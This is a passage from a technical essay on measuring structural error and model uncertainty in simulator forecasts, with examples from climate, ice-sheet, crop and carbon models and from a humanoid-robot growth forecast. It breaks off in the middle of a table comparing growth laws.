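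Later research has not removed the need for outside knowledge. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) still treats describing the discrepancy as a central challenge and repeats Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's point that reliable extrapolation requires meaningful information about the discrepancy.

### Ruling out settings by history matching

In history matching, the analyst rejects parameter settings whose outputs are too far from the measurements and keeps the rest as "not ruled out yet". This is a more modest aim than calibration's, which is to estimate the best parameter values. Researchers developed history matching for oil reservoirs, and Bower and colleagues used it to discard most of the parameter space of their galaxy simulator.

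The analyst first runs the simulator at a limited design and fits an emulator. The emulator then predicts the output at a very large number of new settings, often another Latin-hypercube sample. Each setting gets an implausibility score:

I(θ) = |z − E[f(θ)]| / √(Var[f(θ)] + Var[δ] + Var[ε]).

The numerator is the distance between the measurement z and the emulator's prediction E[f(θ)]. The denominator combines the uncertainties in the emulator, the discrepancy and the measurement. If the analyst expects the simulator to be off in a known direction, they also add the average discrepancy to the prediction. Analysts usually reject settings that score above 3, because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its average.

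Suppose a survey finds 60 fish at year 10, with a standard deviation of 6, and the forecaster allows a standard deviation of 8 for discrepancy. The denominator is √(36 + 64) = 10, with no term for emulator uncertainty because the simulator is run directly. The five logistic runs gave 48, 58, 67, 85 and 98 fish, so their scores are 1.2, 0.2, 0.7, 2.5 and 3.8, and only run 5 is ruled out.

Without an allowance for discrepancy, the denominator is 6. Run 4 then scores 4.2 and is also rejected, although its settings could be correct. A stock that follows the Gompertz equation with run 4's values, r = 0.22 and K = 1,200, would number about 58 at year 10. The *Discussion* in mogp-emulator's software documentation lists wrongly rejecting useful models among the problems caused by ignoring discrepancy, along with overfitting and overconfident predictions.

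With several measurements, the simplest approach is to reject a setting if its highest score exceeds 3. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, did this for a three-parameter predator-prey simulator. They compared 750 runs from a maximin Latin hypercube with artificial data on the first peak in the two populations. With a deliberately generous 15% allowance for discrepancy, 60 runs were kept.

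If analysts judge settings by their highest score, a single measurement whose discrepancy they have set too low can eliminate good settings. This becomes more likely as the number of measurements grows, so some analysts use the second- or third-highest score instead.

### The Amazon in a climate simulator

History matching can also expose structural error when the parameter settings that fit one measurement are incompatible with those that fit another. McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model*, found such a conflict in FAMOUS, a fast, low-resolution climate simulator. They compared observed forest cover in the Amazon, Central Africa, South East Asia and North America with 100 runs from a Latin-hypercube design over seven parameters that control vegetation and soil.

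At first they assumed no discrepancy and gave each observation a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where 1 is complete forest cover. About 12% of 10,000 emulated settings were not ruled out, which seemed to show that FAMOUS could reproduce all four forests.

McNeall and colleagues doubted it. The surviving settings lay near the edges of the parameter space, where the emulator was least certain, and most were compromises that produced too little forest in the Amazon and too much elsewhere. The simulator's standard settings did not survive, because they scored 3.99 for the Amazon, though no more than 1.24 for any other forest.

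The team then looked for the settings that best suited each forest. Settings that suited the other three forests gave the Amazon a forest cover of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 observed. Settings that suited the Amazon gave the other tropical forests about 0.3 too much cover and North America about 0.15 too much. The team also tested the same sample of settings against two forests at a time. Tests against South East Asia and Central Africa gave the same result, keep or reject, for 84% of the settings, compared with only 26% for the Amazon and South East Asia.

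McNeall and colleagues concluded that the FAMOUS simulator had a structural error in the Amazon. They suggested that the error may arise because FAMOUS lacks the deep roots that let real Amazon trees reach water, or because it simulates too little rain there. The climate model on which FAMOUS is based underestimates Amazon rainfall by about 20%.

This interpretation is persuasive, but the data don't rule out others. The team acknowledged that the other three forests could share an error instead, but thought this less likely because the three include both tropical and northern forests. They also gave weight to the standard settings, which reflected long experience with this and related simulators.

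Adding a discrepancy term for the Amazon to the history match raised the share of settings retained from 12% to 57%. Without that term, the structural error had made the parameters look better known than they were. But the average size of the term, about 0.3, was the Amazon shortfall at the standard settings. The estimate of the discrepancy therefore depended on a judgement about the parameters, which was also the problem with the simple machine.

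### Detecting conflicts automatically

With dozens of measurements, finding such conflicts by eye becomes impractical. In *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (September 2026), Yang, Semie and colleagues automate the search. They tested their program on a version of the American atmosphere model CAM6, using 100 Latin-hypercube runs that varied 34 parameters. The measurements to match, called targets, included rainfall, water vapour and radiation, averaged over bands of latitude.

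The program works in four steps:

1. For each target, it fits an emulator that uses only the two most influential parameters.
2. It draws a million settings by Latin-hypercube sampling and keeps those for which the observation lies within two standard deviations of the emulator's prediction. It makes no allowance for structural error.
3. Among targets that depend on the same two parameters, it looks for pairs that almost no setting can satisfy together. It drops the target with the most conflicts and repeats the check.
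4. It combines the remaining constraints across all the parameters. If no setting survives, it searches again with about 100 times as many candidates before concluding that the targets conflict.

The larger search is necessary because an empty result may only mean that the sample was too sparse. If the data restrict each of five parameters to 5% of its range, the surviving region is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%, of the original volume. On average, fewer than one in a million random candidates would fall inside it.

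The main conflict was between the heat that clouds trap and the heat that escapes to space. None of the original 100 runs matched both global averages. In one group of targets, the heat trapped by clouds between 65° and 70° south was in three of the four conflicts, so the program dropped that target first.

After one round, about 0.29% of the original parameter region survived. The best run from the second round had smaller typical errors than standard CAM6 on all eight quantities compared. However, dropping a target does not repair the simulator. When Yang and colleagues removed every cloud-heat target, the new runs matched escaping heat better, but in many latitude bands the observed cloud heat lay outside the range of those runs.

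The program can find only what Yang and colleagues call detectable structural error, a mismatch too large for emulator and observational uncertainty to explain. An imprecise emulator can hide smaller faults. Errors in satellite data can also look like faults in the simulator, and for this test the team assumed the observations were exact.

In a check of the program, ten different simulator runs each took the place of the real observations. The surviving parameter ranges included the true values every time. This is good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because data generated by a simulator contain none of that simulator's structural errors.

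Yang and colleagues prefer dropping a faulty target to tolerating it. In one experiment, loosening the criteria brought back a badly simulated rainfall target, which pushed an ice-cloud parameter into the wrong range. They caution that this may not apply to other methods, since theirs gives every remaining target equal weight. McNeall and colleagues kept the Amazon data and adjusted for the error, which requires an estimate of its size.

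### Internal and external discrepancy

A forecaster can learn about some structural errors without new measurements by changing the simulator's assumptions and seeing how much the output changes. Goldstein and colleagues call the errors that such experiments can assess internal discrepancy. Typical experiments vary a starting value that is normally fixed, let a constant drift over time, add random disturbances or solve the equations on a finer grid. External discrepancy covers the remaining structural errors, including those from processes the modellers knowingly left out, processes nobody has thought of, and assumptions there was no time to test.

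In the fish example, letting r vary a little from year to year would be an internal experiment. Adding a disease outbreak would be another, if the forecaster thinks of it and can program it. A threat to the fish that the forecaster never thinks of remains external.

Goldstein and colleagues ran such experiments on their predator–prey simulator. At each of the 60 surviving settings, they made 200 extra runs with slightly different starting populations and with growth, predation and death rates that varied over time. At the setting they examined in most detail, the starting populations caused most of the spread early on, while the changing rates sometimes caused more of it later. The total spread was well below the 15% they had first allowed.

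These runs also show how errors at different times are related, which a separate allowance for each date would miss. The team used this to forecast the second population peak from the first. For a single quantity, the correction is

new forecast = old forecast + [Cov(y, z) / Var(z)] × (z − expected z),

where z is the measured first peak and y is the second peak. If changes that lower the first peak also tend to lower the second, a first peak below expectations reduces the forecast for the second. The corrected forecasts were closer to the actual second peak, which the team had kept out of the analysis, and had narrower margins.

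The test conditions were favourable. The artificial "real" data came from a more complex version of the same simulator, with different starting populations and slowly changing rates, and the experiments varied exactly these two things. The rates followed a different pattern of change in the experiments than in the data, and the data also contained randomness that the simulator lacked. Still, the team could set external discrepancy at a nominal 2% of the output because it knew, as forecasters of real systems don't, that nothing else important was missing.

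Goldstein and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the confounding in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation because they assess each part of the uncertainty separately instead of estimating all the parts from the same data. The drawback is that the external part depends on judgement.

### Testing envelopes on held-out outcomes

The most direct check on a forecast envelope is to count how often it contains the truth. The forecaster sets some observations aside, builds envelopes from the rest and calculates the coverage, which is the share of held-out outcomes that fall inside. If 90% envelopes contain only 60% of the outcomes, they are too narrow, whatever the cause. If the held-out values are measurements, the envelopes must also allow for measurement error.

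A useful coverage test needs many outcomes. Envelopes with a true coverage of 70% have a 17% chance of containing all five outcomes in a test of five, so a perfect score is weak evidence of higher coverage. With 100 independent outcomes, envelopes with a true coverage of 90% would contain about 90, give or take 3, and those with 70% would contain about 70, give or take 5. Twenty yearly counts of one fish stock are much less informative than single counts from 20 lakes, because a stock above the envelope in one year will probably be above it in the next.

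The held-out cases must also resemble the forecast. Setting aside random measurements of the simple machine at efforts between 0.1 and 4 would test interpolation, and Kennedy and O'Hagan's method should pass. Holding out the highest efforts is a better test for someone who plans to run the machine at an effort of 10, but it still tests only a small step beyond the remaining data. Forecasts over time can be tested similarly by fitting the simulator to early years and checking it against later ones.

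### Quantile curves

Coverage shows how often forecasts miss, but not by how much. In *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) estimate the whole distribution of a simulator's errors over many scenarios, such as different survey questions or operating conditions. The method treats the simulator as a black box, so the errors it measures combine the effects of wrong parameters and wrong structure.

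For each scenario, the analyst collects several real outcomes and several simulated ones. The real outcomes give an estimate of the true quantity and a confidence set around it. The analyst finds the value in this set furthest from the simulator's result and records that distance as a cautious estimate of the error. Sorting these distances across scenarios gives a curve. Its height at 90%, for example, is meant to be a limit that the error stays below in at least 90% of new scenarios.

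A correction is necessary because some confidence sets miss the truth. If the sets have an average confidence level of γ, an analyst who wants the limit for a share τ of scenarios reads the curve at γτ + 1 − γ. With γ = 0.87 and τ = 0.9, that is the curve's 91.3rd percentile.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to four language models from 2024 and 2025 that imitated human respondents on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model gave 200 answers per question, which the team compared with 450 to 500 human answers. GPT-4o had the steadiest errors, with GPT-5 mini close behind, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger errors on their worst questions. All four models beat random answering on more than 80% of the questions but not on the hardest ones, which an average error could have hidden.

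For 235 questions, the finite-sample guarantee is about 10.5 percentage points below the curve's nominal level, even after a further adjustment, so a nominal 90% becomes 79.5%. To check how cautious the curve was, the team also treated the answers of more than 90,000 people as the truth. The curve was far too high with 50 human answers per question but fairly close with 500 or more.

The method requires more than one real outcome per scenario. Suppose many scenarios each produce one yes-or-no outcome, and half of the outcomes are yes. Every scenario may have had an even chance of yes, or half may have been certain to produce yes and the other half certain to produce no. The data would look the same in both cases, but a simulator that always gives 50% would be perfect in the first and badly wrong in the second. The scenarios must also be drawn independently from the same population as the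 new scenario. Lin and colleagues have not extended the method to scenarios that change in character or to simulators whose outputs depend on earlier outputs.

### Forecasts without precedents

These requirements are hardest to meet when the forecast concerns something that has never happened:

| Method | What it needs | What an unprecedented event often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy model | Measurements under similar conditions, or firm knowledge of how the error behaves beyond them | Both |
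| History matching | Measurements that depend on the same parameters and processes as the forecast | Data on processes that matter only in the new conditions |
| Internal experiments | A simulator whose assumptions are easy to change, and a list of changes worth trying | A complete list |
| Coverage test | Many independent outcomes of similar forecasts | Any outcomes |
| Quantile curve | Many scenarios of the same kind, each with several real outcomes | A population of similar scenarios, and repeated outcomes |

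Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers could check their models against earlier shuttle flights. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest of those flights, so applying the results meant assuming that the models' errors would stay similar at that temperature.

Forecasters can look for substitutes, such as broadly similar past events or the early stages of the process itself. But choosing which past events count as similar is also a structural assumption, and early data can look reassuring while the error is still small, as the discrepancy of two fish at year 5 did.

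Wilkinson notes that weather forecasters can learn the discrepancy from data because they get a new outcome every day, but that where data are scarce, experts have to judge it. Goldstein and Rougier offer a thought experiment to help, in which modellers imagine the simulator they would build with unlimited computing power. The modellers first judge how far its output would differ from that of the present simulator, then how far it would still be from reality. Splitting the question this way can make the judgement more careful, but the resulting allowance for discrepancy is still an opinion that nobody can test until the event happens.

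## How much do forecasts change when the model itself is replaced?

When there are no outcomes to check a forecast against, the forecaster can run other simulators of the same system and see how much the forecast changes. The forecaster runs a sample of parameter settings through each simulator, because a single run of each would not separate the effect of the equations from the effect of the parameter values each team chose. The forecaster can then divide the spread of the outputs between the two.

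### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every setting runs through every structure. The output of structure m at setting s then splits into four parts:

yₘₛ = μ + αₘ + βₛ + γₘₛ.

Here μ is the average of all the runs, αₘ is how far structure m's average lies from μ, and βₛ is how far setting s's average lies from μ. The interaction, γₘₛ, is the remainder. The variances of the last three terms add up to the total variance. In the fish example, which uses the same five settings in both growth equations, the choice of equation accounts for 60% of the variance, the settings for 30% and the interaction for 10%. The interaction arises because faster growth adds many more fish in the logistic equation than in the Gompertz one.

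Svenhag, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Parametric Contributions to Aerosol Effective Radiative Forcing Uncertainty*, study how airborne particles affect the planet's energy balance by applying identical parameter ranges to two climate simulators. They treat the remaining difference between the outputs as a measure of structural uncertainty. Their first results show that in both simulators, sea-salt emissions contributed heavily to uncertainty about how much light the particles block. A more varied set of parameters drove the uncertainty about the energy balance. The researchers chose the parameters using an earlier study of one of the two simulators, so the design could miss a parameter that matters only in the other.

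Most simulators have some parameters that others lack, which makes full crossing impossible. The forecaster can then use a nested design, with a separate parameter sample for each structure:

yₘₚ = μ + αₘ + βₘₚ,

where βₘₚ is the effect of the pth parameter set within structure m. The law of total variance then gives the two shares, and any interaction counts as part of the spread within structures.

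### What the simulators must have in common

Either design compares simulators fairly only if they all forecast the same quantity under the same conditions. If one wheat model ran with a wet year's weather and another with a dry year's, the difference between their forecasts would partly be due to the weather.

In *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties*, Coulon, Klose and colleagues (2025) used two ice-sheet simulators, Kori-ULB and PISM, to forecast how much melting Antarctic ice will raise sea level. They drew Latin-hypercube samples of 400 settings for Kori-ULB and 300 for PISM, and ran every setting under a low-emission and a very-high-emission scenario, for a total of 1,400 runs. Both simulators used the same historical climate, the same four climate models for the future and the same 16-kilometre grid. The team also weighted each simulator's runs by how well they matched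 the same estimates of recent ice loss.

The two simulators still started from different reconstructions of the ice sheet in 1950, so the "structural" part of the spread includes the effect of the starting state. Their sea-level outputs were also not quite the same quantity. The team converted ice loss into sea level by the same method for both, but PISM's bedrock responds to lost ice over a wider area, which raises its sea-level figures over many centuries.

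Coulon and colleagues report each emission scenario separately, so their structural share describes disagreement about the ice once emissions are given.

### How large the shares are

Alderman and Stanfill (2017), in *Quantifying model-structure- and parameter-driven uncertainties in spring wheat phenology prediction*, calibrated three models of wheat development for 30 varieties. They then compared how much uncertainty came from the parameters and how much from the model structure when forecasting the number of days until the ears emerged and until the grain matured.

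Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2025), in *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?*, reanalysed three studies that were open to any modelling group. Thirty groups took part, using 23 model structures. All of them received the same weather, soil and crop-management information and the same calibration measurements, but each fitted its model in its own way. Three of the structures were used by more than one group, and the differences between groups with the same structure gave an estimate of the parameter variance.

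Smallman, Milodowski and colleagues (2021) forecast the carbon stored in Brazil's plants and soils in *Parameter uncertainty dominates C-cycle forecast errors over most of Brazil*. They calibrated five versions of one simulator separately for each of 702 map squares, then ran all five to 2100 under four climate scenarios.

| Comparison | Structures | Parameter sets | Output | Share due to structure |
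|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coulon and colleagues | 2 ice-sheet simulators | Latin-hypercube samples of 400 and 300 | Antarctic contribution to sea level | Up to 40% this century; by 2300, 50% with low emissions and almost nothing with very high emissions |
| Alderman and Stanfill | 3 wheat models | Bayesian calibration for each variety | Days to ear emergence and to maturity | 22–70% |
| Wallach and colleagues | 23 wheat models | One set from each participating group | Dates of growth stages after the seedlings emerge | 31% on average |
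| Smallman and colleagues | 5 versions of a carbon simulator | Bayesian calibration for each map square | Change in carbon in living plants by 2100 | 21% |

For the 21% in the last row, Smallman and colleagues compared the width of the 90% range from parameters with the gap between the highest and lowest of the five median forecasts. This is not a share of variance, so it is only roughly comparable with the other figures.

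The Antarctic sea-level forecast under low emissions depends heavily on the choice of simulator. For 2100, PISM's 90% range runs from a 3-centimetre fall in sea level to a 4-centimetre rise, while Kori-ULB's runs from a 1-centimetre to a 33-centimetre rise, with a median of 9. A team using only PISM would have published a narrow range that excluded Kori-ULB's median, even though the range was based on 300 well-spread runs and checked against satellite-era data. By 2300, the medians are 3 centimetres for PISM and 1.10 metres for Kori-ULB. Most of the disagreement comes from West Antarctica, where PISM also underestimates the thinning that satellites have observed.

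Parameters matter most in the French wheat studies, where they accounted for 92–93% of the variance between groups in the date when stems begin to lengthen. The averages over all data sets are less certain because they rest on three structures with at most four groups each. As a check, Wallach and colleagues had 19 groups recalibrate their models by a common procedure, and used the change in each group's forecast to estimate the parameter variance. The average parameter share was again 69%. This gives the first estimate some support, but the second reused its structural variance, so the two are not fully independent.

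A new model structure can also change how much the parameters affect the forecast. *Model structures amplify uncertainty in predicted soil carbon responses to climate change* compares a conventional soil simulator with one that tracks carbon at different depths and one that represents microbes. The conventional simulator always predicted that the soil's response to climate change would add to warming. The two newer ones gave much wider ranges, which also included responses that reduce warming. Sampling only the conventional simulator's parameters would therefore have understated the parameter uncertainty in the newer ones and given false confidence about the direction of the effect.

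Soil models also differ in their estimates of past change. In *Carbon cycle confidence and uncertainty*, the world's soils either gained or lost more than 20 billion tonnes of carbon between 1901 and 2010, depending on the model.

### Why the shares change

Whether parameters or model structure contributes more uncertainty can depend on which of the simulators' outputs is being forecast. Alderman and Stanfill found that parameters were the largest source of uncertainty for the date of ear emergence, and structure for the date of maturity. Wallach and colleagues found a similar shift in Australian data. The parameter variance fell from 103 squared days for stem growth to 30 for maturity, while the structural variance rose from 46 to 91. The parameter share dropped from 66% to 24%.

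In river forecasts, the main source of uncertainty also depends on which output is being forecast. *Evaluation of the impact of multi-source uncertainties* combined eight weather forecasts, four hydrological models and 1,000 parameter sets for the Chitan Basin in China. Accuracy for high flows depended largely on the quality of the weather forecast, while the hydrological models' structures, parameters and interactions caused most of the uncertainty about low flows. This makes physical sense because floods carry recent rain, while flow in a dry spell depends on how the ground stores and releases water. In *Uncertainty in hydrological analysis of climate change*, the choice of climate model could matter ten times as much as the hydrological parameters for direct runoff, but their relative importance differed for soil moisture and groundwater.

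The forecast horizon matters because the sources of uncertainty grow at different speeds. With very high emissions, the median forecasts of Kori-ULB and PISM differ by 6 centimetres in both 2100 and 2300. Between those years, each simulator's own 90% range becomes more than ten times as wide, as strong warming makes the uncertain parameters for surface melting more important. By 2300, the difference between the simulators therefore accounts for almost none of the total spread.

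Kori-ULB and PISM both project several metres of sea-level rise by 2300, an agreement that Coulon and colleagues call robust. But the totals are similar partly because regional differences cancel. Kori-ULB's median loss from West Antarctica is 2.29 metres and PISM's is 1.39, while PISM projects more loss from East Antarctica and the Antarctic Peninsula. If the climate of 2300 then persists, the medians diverge to 6.1 and 13.6 metres by the year 3000, partly because the simulators treat the bedrock differently.

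The share of forecast variance due to model structure depends on how wide the parameter ranges are. If the output is roughly linear in the parameters, doubling every range quadruples the forecast variance due to the parameters. A structural share of 50% then falls to 20%, even though the model structures are the same.

Earlier studies of plant development generally found structure more important than Wallach and colleagues did, probably because they defined parameter uncertainty more narrowly. Those studies varied a fixed list of parameters, or allowed only for errors in the measurements. Wallach and colleagues counted every difference in how real groups set up and fitted the same model, including which parameters they chose to fit. The groups had no measurements of seedling emergence dates to fit, and parameters accounted for only 41% of the variance in their predictions of those dates.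 Having data increased the parameter share because groups used the data differently. When they all followed the common calibration procedure, total variability fell by 22% and prediction error by 11%.

The analyst also decides which choices count as structural. Kori-ULB offers five formulas for melting beneath floating ice, and Coulon and colleagues sampled the formula as if it were a parameter, but they used only one formula in PISM. They suggest that earlier ice-sheet comparisons attributed a larger share of the forecast spread to structure because those studies used more simulators but varied fewer parameters, so differences in parameter values counted as structural.

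The order of the calculation can also affect the simulator's share of the variance. Only Kori-ULB varied the melting formula, so some of the variance could belong either to that choice or to the choice of simulator. The team assigned variance to one factor at a time, starting with the simulator.

### Why the available models may be too similar

A structural variance estimated from a few models describes the uncertainty about all plausible structures only if those models are representative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that climate comparisons usually include the models whose teams choose to take part, a practice called "model democracy". Climate scientists have no reliable, agreed criteria for leaving models out. Wallach and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their volunteers were probably not a random sample.

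Very small samples would give a poor estimate of the spread between models even if teams picked structures at random. With two models drawn from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With 20 models, it runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate.

A more serious objection is that models resemble one another. Modellers borrow code and equations, calibrate against the same data and leave out the same poorly understood processes. Smallman and colleagues' five versions all assume that a forest regrows as forest after people remove its trees, that recent patterns of fire continue to 2100, and that one climate model is right about each scenario. Comparing these versions therefore could not show how much any of these assumptions matters, and Smallman and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of structures limited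 the structural share.

The two Antarctic simulators, Kori-ULB and PISM, both omit the possible rapid collapse of tall ice cliffs where the ice sheet meets the sea. A simulator that includes it gave 6.9 to 13.6 metres of sea-level rise by 2300 under similarly high emissions, while the widest 90% range from Kori-ULB and PISM reached only 5.95 metres. Comparing Kori-ULB with PISM could not have revealed this difference, because neither includes the process. Scientists have few observations of cliff collapse, and the study with the higher figures sampled few other uncertainties, so its range is no more complete.

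Different models can also err in the same direction for less obvious reasons. Antarctica's observed ice loss between 1992 and 2020 was about 92 billion tonnes a year. The calibrated medians were too low in both models, at 77 billion tonnes for Kori-ULB and 59 billion for PISM, though both 90% ranges included the observed value.

A little algebra shows how shared errors mislead. Write the error of model i as

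eᵢ = c + dᵢ,

where c is the error that all the models share and dᵢ is the model's own. The correlation between any two models' errors is

ρ = Var c / (Var c + Var d).

The spread between the models depends only on d. Averaging many models removes d but leaves c untouched. If the errors are normally distributed and there are very many models, the consequences are:

| Correlation ρ | Number of independent models whose average would be as accurate | How often the models' central 90% range contains the truth |
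|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 42% |

The range is right when ρ is 0.5, because the truth then behaves like one more model from the same collection. It is too wide at lower correlations and too narrow at higher ones. We cannot tell from the outputs alone which row applies, since adding the same error to every model leaves their differences unchanged, but past outcomes can help. For the ten oil-price models of 1980, the lower end of the 90% range was twice the actual price, which suggests a high correlation.

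Each team usually submits only its best-tuned version, which narrows climate ensembles further. Carslaw and colleagues cite the Japanese climate model MIROC3, for which varying the parameters produced plausible versions that would eventually warm by 4 to 10°C if carbon dioxide doubled. The version entered in the international comparison was at the lower end of that range, so the published spread understated the uncertainty that the modellers had found in their own experiments.

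### Weighting by skill and independence

One response is to give less weight to models that fit observations badly or nearly duplicate another model. A scheme that climate scientists use gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/a²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/b²)],

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from the observations, Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j, and the sum covers all the other models. The analyst chooses a and b, which set how far apart two things must be to count as different. Suppose three models fit the data equally well, two of them are identical and the third is very different. The identical pair get a quarter of the weight each, and the third gets half. Copying a model no longer gives it extra votes.

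Giving less weight to models with similar outputs corrects for double-counting, but not for an error that all the models share. Two models may agree because their teams used the same code, or because separate teams got the physics right. In the second case, the formula wrongly reduces their influence on the forecast.

Skill is also hard to score. Coulon and colleagues found that weighting PISM's runs by total ice loss favoured runs that lost too much ice in the Antarctic Peninsula, because that offset losing too little in West Antarctica. Weights between simulators could reward compensating errors in the same way. Carslaw and colleagues cite another climate model, several versions of which were consistent with today's climate but had very different temperature histories over roughly the past century. A good fit to one set of observations may therefore be weak evidence of skill on another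 output.

They also object to down-weighting individual models when each has contributed only one tuned version, because a poor fit may come from a model's parameter values instead of its structure. They recommend running a parameter sample for every model and using history matching to reject the settings that fit badly. This would extend the crossed or nested design to a whole international comparison, but it would take a lot of computing. By their rule of thumb of five to ten runs per parameter, ten models with 30 parameters each would need 1,500 to 3,000 runs. As a less demanding first step, they suggest that each team submit a few versions that span its model's range of behaviour.

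### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging, which Draper used on the *Challenger* data, weights each model structure by the average probability it gives the observations over its input distribution, so the weights depend on the parameter ranges.

If a forecaster makes the uniform range of one parameter in a model structure ten times as wide and all the added values fit badly, that structure's weight relative to the others falls by about a factor of ten, even though its best settings fit as well as before. A large dataset can also make the weighted average of the structures' forecasts overconfident. Suppose two structures are both wrong, but one makes each independent observation 1.1 times as probable as the other does. After 100 observations, the odds have moved in its favour by a factor of almost 14,000. The average is then effectively that structure's forecast alone, and the structural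 variance has nearly vanished.

### Building different models on purpose

Modellers can instead choose structures that differ in a process they suspect is important. Smallman and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding processes one at a time. Adding a water cycle cut the estimated uptake of carbon by photosynthesis by about 30% in Brazil's dry regions, but calibration compensated by changing other parts of the simulator, so current net uptake hardly changed. The forecast changed more. Under the middle scenario, the two versions without a water cycle forecast about 75 billion tonnes of extra stored carbon by 2100, and the next two, which had one, forecast about 40 billion. The fifth version also tracked dead wood, and its forecast returned to about 75 billion.

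Unlike most collections of volunteers' models, a designed set like this shows which assumptions change the forecast. It doesn't show how probable each assumption is, and it still omits processes nobody has thought of. Here, every version's 90% range also included a net loss of carbon, so the direction of change would remain uncertain even if the structural questions were settled.

### Keeping the forecasts separate

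*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that the problem of combining climate models into one projection remains unresolved, and describes partial identification as an alternative. Economists use this term when the evidence narrows the answer to a set of possibilities but doesn't determine which is right. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied the idea to climate models in 2021.

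A coastal planner could do something similar with the two Antarctic simulators. For each possible sea wall height, the planner calculates the regret under each forecast, meaning the extra cost compared with the best height for that forecast. The planner then picks the height with the smallest maximum regret. This method doesn't require probabilities for the simulators, so it avoids the arguments about weights. However, the choice depends on which forecasts are included, and collapsing ice cliffs would affect the chosen height only if the planner added a forecast that includes them.

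## What have sampled ranges in forecasts about AI left fixed?

Some forecasts about AI also come from running a simulator at many sampled settings. Most use ordinary random draws (Monte Carlo sampling) instead of Latin hypercubes, but the spread of results still can't measure errors in the equations that all the runs share. What those equations leave out varies widely between forecasts.

### When robots might outnumber people

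In *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel used a Latin hypercube to study what it would take for humanoid robots to become as numerous as people. Nobody has counted the world's humanoid robots, so they started from two published figures: a demographer's estimate of about 10,000 in 2025 and Morgan Stanley's projection of about a billion in 2050. For the years between, they took the timing of a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States and scaled it up to the world.

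Robots in their simulator come from two sources. People build them in factories, and at some later date robots begin to help build more robots. With factories alone, the fitted curve reaches about 4 billion robots in 2100, when the United Nations expects 10.2 billion people. The sampled runs therefore ask how productive the robots themselves would have to be. After the date when robots start building robots, these runs drop the factories and use

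da/dt = a [r e^(Ka) − 1/L].

Here a is the number of robots in billions, r is the rate at which each robot contributes to new ones, and L is the average service life in years. K is a feedback, and when it is positive, each robot becomes more productive as the stock grows. At K = 0.1, a robot in a stock of 10.2 billion is 2.8 times as productive as one in a very small stock, and at K = −0.1 it is 0.36 times as productive.

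Zaccone and colleagues used Latin-hypercube sampling to draw 4,096 points over five inputs. For each point, they solved for the value of r that makes the number of robots equal the number of people in 2100.

| Input | Range | Rank correlation with the required r |
|---|---|---|
| Service life | 5 to 20 years | −0.677 |
| Year robots start building robots | 2030 to 2050 | −0.449 |
| Feedback K | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.443 |
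| Robots in 2050 | 0.3 to 2 billion | −0.118 |
| Robots in 2025 | 1,000 to 100,000 | −0.092 |

The median required rate was 0.178 a year, or one new robot per existing robot every 5.6 years. In the central 95% of runs, the required rate was between 0.095 and 0.340. This range doesn't indicate how likely robots are to reach the required rate. Zaccone and colleagues call the input ranges "deliberately broad epistemic envelopes" and the result a "95% design interval". They describe the sample as a design for propagating uncertainty, not a posterior distribution, which would have to come from data.

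The correlation with service life makes sense because robots that last longer need replacing less often. Zaccone and colleagues explain the correlation with the starting year by noting that a later start means a larger initial stock, which more than makes up for the shorter time left before 2100.

That explanation depends on the assumption that the factories shut when robots start building robots. For robots that last ten years, with K = 0, the required rate in the sampled equation falls from about 0.24 to about 0.15 as the start moves from 2030 to 2050. If the factories keep running, a start in 2050 requires about 0.13, and an earlier start requires even less, because the robots' own production adds to the factories' output for longer. The second-strongest correlation in the table would therefore change sign. The team dropped the factories to be cautious, since extra factory output could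 only lower the required rate, but this assumption also determined the direction of one main input's effect.

### A threshold that every run shares

Zaccone and colleagues conclude that the date when robots overtake people depends strongly on the scenario, but that a production threshold is "structurally more robust". They define the threshold with the number

P = r L e^(Ka).

The stock grows when P is above 1 and shrinks when P is below 1. This threshold follows from dividing the model's equation by a, and all 4,096 runs use that equation, so every run would contain the threshold whether or not real robots multiplied in this way. The sample does show how far above the threshold the robots would have to start in order to catch up with people by 2100. The product rL had a median of 2.08 and a 95% design interval of 1.21 to 3.44.

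A weak version of the claim is true under any model structure, because any stock grows only when additions exceed losses. The stronger version, that robots can pass a threshold beyond which their growth sustains itself, requires their output to rise with their numbers. If a fixed group of chip plants could supply parts for only 100 million robots a year, the stock a, in billions, would instead follow da/dt = 0.1 − a/L, where L is a robot's life in years. With a ten-year life, the stock would level off at a billion however hard the robots worked. This equation has no such threshold, and no setting of the five inputs makes the simulator use it.

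The team did compare alternative equations earlier. They fitted five growth laws for factory-built robots to the twelve points of the 2025–2050 scenario, forcing each through the first and last points. One was a simpler version of their own law, and the table gives the other four. The last column extends each fitted curve past 2050, which Zaccone and colleagues did only for the law they chose.

| Growth law | Typical miss between 2025 and 2050 | If the curve continues |
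|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Factor of 7.2 | Passes 10 billion robots in 2055 |
| Logistic | Factor of 1.6 | 1 billion in 2100 |
| Gompertz | Factor of 1.2 | About 6 billion in 2100 |
| The law they chose | Factor of 1.03 | 4 billion in 2100 |

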